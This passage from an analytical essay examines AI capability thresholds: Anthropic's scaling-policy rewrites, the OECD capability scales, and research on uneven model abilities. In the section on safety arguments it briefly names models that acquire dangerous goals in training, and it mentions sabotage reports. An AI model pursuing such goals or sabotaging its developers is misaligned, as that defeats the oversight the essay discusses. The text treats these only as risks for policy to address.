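The May wording is easier to test because it specifies whose expertise the model has to replace. Evaluators could give the same harmless design problems to leading specialists and to teams of recent graduates using the model, then compare the results. Recruiting would be difficult, since twenty specialists out of three hundred would be nearly 7% of everyone qualified. The "end-to-end" requirement would remain hard to test because nobody can safely carry out the final steps, and a model that replaces the specialist only in the design work may not meet the definition.

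### The "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic had expected that if a model clearly reached one of its thresholds, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. When it explained the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) admitted that this had mostly failed, because fixed capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

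Biology is its example of this "zone of ambiguity." Anthropic's models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either, and the wet-lab trial didn't settle the question. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

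Anthropic blames the immaturity of model evaluation for these problems. That is fair for biology, where better trials could narrow the uncertainty, but it doesn't explain the trouble with the research threshold. No test could have settled whether "compress two years" of progress referred to productivity or pace. Anthropic had to decide that itself, and could have done so before publishing the sentence.

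### From prescribed tests to written arguments

Anthropic stopped prescribing tests in October 2024. Under the old approach, it had replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks with ones it considered better, then acknowledged in its review of the first year that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment for this change. The February 2026 rewrite made the policy less prescriptive about safeguards too. Anthropic no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Instead, it recommends that a developer whose model passes a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely.

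For automated research, the argument should cover three dangers:

- outsiders, including groups backed by powerful states, who misuse or steal a model;
- insiders, up to and including the chief executive;
- models that have acquired dangerous goals in training.

An argument can draw on evidence that no task suite contains, such as security reviews and records of how staff use a model, and a single score isn't enough to establish it. But outsiders can't check it by recalculating a result, so much depends on who judges it. Anthropic thinks independent bodies should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. METR's reviews are an early trial of this idea, and they show that a reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion about risk while doubting its claim about a threshold.

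### Did the rewrite weaken Anthropic's commitments?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) opens with a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy omits it. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also point out that reaching AI R&D-4 would have obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks. Anthropic dropped that requirement along with the level, two weeks after saying that the level was getting hard to rule out. The timing looks bad, although the company had already begun writing the sabotage reports by then.

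Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, also complained about the lost commitments. thezvi reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered his criticisms of the company by listing costly decisions it had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Williams and Freund accept much of this. They add that the old promise always had an escape clause and gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold reached, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep.

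In November, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold it could have gone on calling uncertain, which fits the point about incentives. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The July policy doesn't require either measure when the threshold is met, and nothing in it would stop Anthropic from reversing them.

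## The OECD capability scales and uneven AI abilities

In June 2025, the OECD published descriptions of AI capability levels to show policymakers, in terms non-specialists can follow, how closely AI matches human abilities. Reaching a level doesn't trigger any safeguards. A developer's threshold usually describes one dangerous capability, but each OECD level describes several abilities, and an AI system may have only some of them.

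The descriptions, called the AI Capability Indicators, consist of nine scales with five levels each. Two scales, manipulation (handling objects) and robotic intelligence, are about robots. The other seven cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking); and memory, learning and knowledge. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness but left it out of the release.

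### How the OECD wrote the levels and rated AI

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers everything people can do in that area. The experts put what AI had already achieved in the lower levels and what remained in the upper ones.

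The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI at level 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and at level 2 on the other five scales. The OECD acknowledges that all nine ratings are 2 or 3 partly because of how it built the scales. The ratings date from November 2024, before most reasoning models and agents, so they are a poor guide to current systems. The OECD planned an update for early 2026, but in July its website still presented the indicators as a beta version.

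Ideally, each level would have formal tests that both people and AI systems could take. The OECD found very different amounts of evidence for different scales:

- For language, the experts reviewed about half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use, each with at least one major benchmark.
- For vision, they examined 120 applications. They also rated 32 component abilities using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and the answers of ChatGPT 4o.
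- For knowledge, learning and memory, they studied how systems were designed instead of how well they performed.
- For creativity, they found no comprehensive benchmark and relied on examples.

The upper levels have the fewest tests, so experts estimated AI's performance there. Their estimates weren't always consistent. On the knowledge scale, experts expected AI to keep inventing facts until level 5, while on the metacognition scale, other experts put the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD plans to start developing tests for the missing levels in 2027. Until those tests exist, a claim that no system has reached level 4 or 5 depends heavily on expert opinion.

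Each rating also describes the best performance by any AI system, so the nine ratings together don't describe a single system. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* reports that older rule-based programs earned the level 2 rating on problem solving, while large language models reached only level 1. On creativity, the game-playing program AlphaZero reached level 3, while language models were typically at level 2.

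### The abilities inside one level

The table divides the OECD's wording for levels 2 and 4 among the language scale's six dimensions. A modality is a form of communication, such as text or speech, and a corpus is a body of text.

| Dimension | Level 2 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "grammatically correct language" | "Appropriately interprets context in communication" |
| Knowledge | "single-corpus knowledge" | "web-scale world knowledge" |
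| Reasoning | "basic problem solving and analytics" | "complex subject analysis" |
| Modalities | "two different modalities" | "all modalities" |
| Languages | "the most well-resourced languages" | "a highly diverse set of languages", including some with few resources |
| Learning | "Model updates may involve major architectural changes" | "Continuous learning allows major version releases without significant architectural changes" |

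The Level 4 description therefore contains at least six claims, and a system could satisfy any one of them without the others. The last claim is partly about how developers update their product, and no language test could measure that part.

The OECD gives two rules for placing an AI system at a level. Its overview requires "most aspects" of the level. On that basis, the OECD put language models at level 3 for language even though they invented facts and couldn't learn as they went along. In its chapter on method, the OECD writes that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level, although a particular system may lack some.

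The example tasks on the metacognition scale show that a level can easily mislead. At level 1, a robot adapts a soup recipe for lactose-intolerant guests and cooks it. At level 5, an assistant finds a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse and emails it to someone. The levels are meant to reflect only how much a system must monitor its own thinking, but each task also requires other abilities. A current software agent might well complete the level 5 task but certainly couldn't complete the level 1 task, because it couldn't cook the soup.

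### Why bundles work for people

Level descriptions in school tests also bundle abilities. A fourth-grader whose total score falls at Basic is credited with all the skills listed in the description of that level. This is a reasonable shortcut because, in people, skills tend to occur together and develop in a similar order. Most pupils who can subtract with borrowing can also subtract without it.

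Suppose 50 of 100 pupils have two skills, 40 have neither, 5 have only the first and 5 have only the second. A pupil chosen at random has a 55% chance of having the second skill, but a pupil who passes a perfect test of the first has a 91% chance (50 of 55). If the skills were unrelated, the chance would stay at 55%. A test of some abilities can therefore support a claim about others only if the abilities tend to occur together in the group being tested.

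Even people can have uneven language skills. Graham, who co-wrote the OECD's language scale, notes that assessors usually divide human language ability into reading, writing, listening and speaking. Someone who learned a language at home may speak it fluently but be unable to write it, and a single score wouldn't show this.

AI systems have jagged profiles, meaning they do some things people find hard and fail at others people find easy. The OECD's experts found this on the problem-solving scale. Language models could take on problems described in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but the OECD judged them closer to level 1 in the kinds of problem they could handle.

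### One system under four rules

Suppose a translation system works with speech, text and sign language in 200 languages and interprets context well, but can't solve even simple problems. On the six dimensions, it might be at level 4 for meaning, modalities and languages, level 3 for knowledge and learning, and level 1 for reasoning. It would then meet half of the criteria for level 4 but not the reasoning criterion for level 2.

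| Rule | Result for the translation system | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 6 = 3.2 | Level 3 |
| Most parts | Five parts reach level 3, but only three reach level 4 | Level 3 |
| All parts | Reasoning reaches only level 1 | Level 1 |
| Highest part reached | Three parts reach level 4 | Level 4 |

A system with five 3s and one 4 would have the same average, though it has no serious weakness. Under the most-parts rule, the translation system would move up to level 4 if its knowledge improved by one level, even though it still couldn't solve simple problems.

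The OECD (2026) has used the nine indicators to estimate which occupations AI could affect over the next 5 to 10 years, by comparing AI's capabilities with what each occupation requires. If such a comparison uses one level per scale, it can underestimate or overestimate what a system can do. A subtitling job might need level 4 for meaning, modalities and languages, but very little reasoning. The translation system, rated 3 overall, would seem unable to do the job although it meets every requirement. A help-desk job might need level 2 on all six dimensions. The same system would seem to exceed the requirements, but it couldn't diagnose a fault in a customer's printer.

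### What factor analyses have found

Researchers have used factor analysis to look for abilities that occur together in AI models. Factor analysis is a statistical method for identifying a few underlying abilities that could explain the differences in many test-takers' scores on many tests.

The ADeLe Team, researchers who have developed an alternative method, say the results disagree. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general factor. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used a similar method, principal component analysis, and found two components, which he named in the title of his essay, *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness*. He named the second after Anthropic's Claude models.

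The ADeLe Team gives two reasons for the disagreement. One is that the population of models keeps changing. An ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, explains none of the differences between them, so it doesn't appear as a factor. The other is that the benchmarks cover too little. Burnham, for example, used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests. Psychologists, by contrast, have spent decades assembling varied tests for people, whose abilities have a much more stable structure.

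The Epoch Capabilities Index puts all models on one scale, which makes it convenient for tracking overall progress. The ADeLe Team objects that the scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added, and that a single dimension explains and predicts less than several dimensions would.

The team also thinks that models can't have both jagged profiles and only one to three underlying abilities. But these claims can both be true, because a factor analysis explains differences in scores between models, while a jagged profile is a pattern within one model.

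### Strong correlations between uneven scores

For example, Lothritz and Cabot (2025), in *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, gave 45 language models official Luxembourgish exams, with 630 questions on vocabulary, grammar, reading and conversation.

Among the eight largest models, published grammar and reading scores correlate at about .96. In a principal component analysis of just these two scores, one general ability would account for 98% of the variance, since (1 + .96) / 2 = .98. Yet all eight models did worse on grammar than on reading, by 5.5 to 19 percentage points.

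This gap doesn't affect the correlation, which only measures whether models that do well on one test also do well on the other. If every model had scored another 30 points lower on grammar, the correlation would be the same. Part of the gap may be due to the format, because many comprehension questions were true-or-false and easy to guess. But there were large differences within vocabulary too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered all 23 questions on adjectives, but only 43% of the 21 on idioms.

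A correlation also depends on which models are included. Lothritz and Cabot had the models write short descriptions of Wikipedia articles, and another model graded the grammar. The correlation between grammar grades and exam scores was .66 among small models, .77 among medium-sized ones and .78 among large ones, but only .39 across all models. Many medium-sized models did worse on the exams than random guessing would, yet wrote better than some models with high exam scores. The exam scores of these medium-sized models may understate their knowledge, because the researchers counted an answer as invalid if it strayed too far from the options given.

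Exam scores sometimes didn't predict performance on a different task. When the large models wrote news headlines, the correlation between their exam scores and their grammar was only .09. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result gives little support for using exam scores to make claims about an ability the exams didn't test.

### Models that do better at harder levels

The Luxembourgish exams follow the European scale for language learners, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for proficient users. Each level had just over 100 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the large models.

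| Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.3 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 68.9 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 92.3 | 85.6 | 79.6 | 84.8 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 92.3 | 83.7 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 72.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 78.8 | 39.4 | 49.5 | 59.8 | 56.2 | 47.6 |

Scores mostly fall as the exams get harder, so the human scale has some use for models. But Llama 3.1 did worse at A2 than at any higher level. With a hypothetical pass mark of 45%, it would pass every exam except A2. It would then be placed at A1 under a rule that requires passing all lower levels too, but at C2 under a rule that counts only the highest level passed. Examiners seldom face this problem with people, because they can assume that someone who passes C2 knows what A2 covers.

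DeepSeek-R1 scored 10 points higher at C2 than at C1, but with so few questions, that difference could be chance. Llama's 20-point gap between A2 and B2 is much harder to explain by chance.

Seven of the eight large models also did better at B2 than at B1, and Lothritz and Cabot couldn't explain why. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for human learners, or the B2 exam may have been too easy for its level. Human scores on the same questions would help to settle this, because if people also did better at B2, the problem would be the exam.

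A good C2 result also means less for a model than for a person. The researchers made the open questions multiple-choice and replaced the listening recordings with transcripts, and the exams didn't include speaking or extended writing. Newer models would probably score higher, but a higher average wouldn't show that their abilities had become more even.

Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, applied the Interagency Language Roundtable (ILR) scale to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The US government uses this 0-to-5 scale to assess people's language skills. Baluta, a former ILR assessor, gave Claude 12 prompts in each of six European languages, three times each, and reviewed some of the 216 responses in detail.

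Claude's command of Romanian culture varied with the subject. In a description of a rainy city, it compared umbrellas to mushrooms springing up after rain, which Baluta considers a distinctly Romanian image. But when asked in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who had died, it gave generic advice and didn't mention any Romanian Orthodox mourning customs. A Romanian who could write that description would almost certainly know those customs.

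This is a problem for Baluta's proposed measure, which rates a response by the level a person would need to have written it. A person at that level would have other abilities too, but the model may not. The study is also limited evidence because Baluta was the only rater, whereas official ILR ratings typically require two. She doesn't report the ILR ratings of the responses, so readers can't tell whether Claude's level differed between languages, which was her main question.

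### Predicting results from a profile

The ADeLe Team starts from a list of abilities instead of trying to discover them in the scores. Zhou and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2026. It has 18 scales, covering abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and it works in three steps:

1. Rate how much of each ability a question demands, using a written guide for each scale.
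2. Work out from a model's past answers how its success rate falls as each demand rises. This gives the model's profile.
3. Compare the profile with the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will get it right.

The team tested the method on 15 models. It measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores .5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The average was .82 for new questions from familiar tasks and .80 for questions from unfamiliar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, scores ranged from .73 for the smallest Llama model to .85 for GPT-4o.

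The small drop on unfamiliar tasks is encouraging because it suggests that a profile can help predict performance on tasks nobody has tried. But an AUROC of .80 still means that, given one success and one failure, the method ranks the failure as the likelier success about one time in five. All 15 models date from before March 2025, when the team released the first version of the method. The team is asking other researchers to help extend the scales to more powerful models and agents.

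The method can also check content alignment. For each of 14 benchmarks, the team compared a list of the abilities it was claimed to measure with a list of those it did measure. The two lists shared at most 40% of their combined abilities, and for nine benchmarks they shared none. These results depend on the team's own definitions of the 18 abilities, but a developer could apply the same check to a dangerous-capability suite.

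The team mainly criticizes the OECD for having experts assign the levels without using experimental results to build the profiles. The team accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and can still be useful to policymakers.

### Getting one decision from an uneven profile

A developer has to release or withhold a model as a whole, so it eventually needs a yes-or-no answer from the model's ability profile. It can get one by writing the threshold as a profile too, listing each route to a harm and the minimum level of every ability that the route requires. A model would reach the threshold if it met all the minimums for any one route.

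Suppose the harm is telephone fraud in foreign languages. A model working alone might need level 3 for meaning and modalities, and level 2 for reasoning. The invented translation system would fall short on reasoning. But a criminal who did the planning would need only the system's language skills, so the system would reach the threshold with the criminal's help. Averaging the system's levels would hide the difference between these two cases.

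When a threshold sets several minimum scores, test errors add up. Suppose a model meets six minimums, and each test has a 90% chance of correctly showing that it does. If the errors are independent, the model passes all six tests only 53% of the time (0.9^6), and the developer would wrongly place it below the threshold the other 47%. A cautious developer would therefore treat an ability as missing only if the results made it unlikely that the model had it.

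Developers could instead derive level descriptions from AI results, much as NAEP's experts used item mapping to write theirs from pupils' results. Each level would then group only abilities that occur together in models. But those abilities might not occur together in the next generation of models, and developers would have no data on dangerous abilities that no model has yet shown. Human abilities change little over time, which gives the OECD a good reason to base its scales on them.

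Developers can use AI test results to decide which abilities need separate tests. If two abilities have risen and fallen together across many kinds of model, a developer can save time by testing one more thoroughly than the other, as long as it rechecks the pattern with each new model. If some models have done well on one and poorly on the other, each ability needs its own test and minimum.

The OECD could make its ratings more useful without changing the scales. Its experts already describe language ability on six dimensions, so they could publish a rating for each dimension alongside a system's overall level. Employers, schools and regulators could then check the abilities that matter for their decisions.
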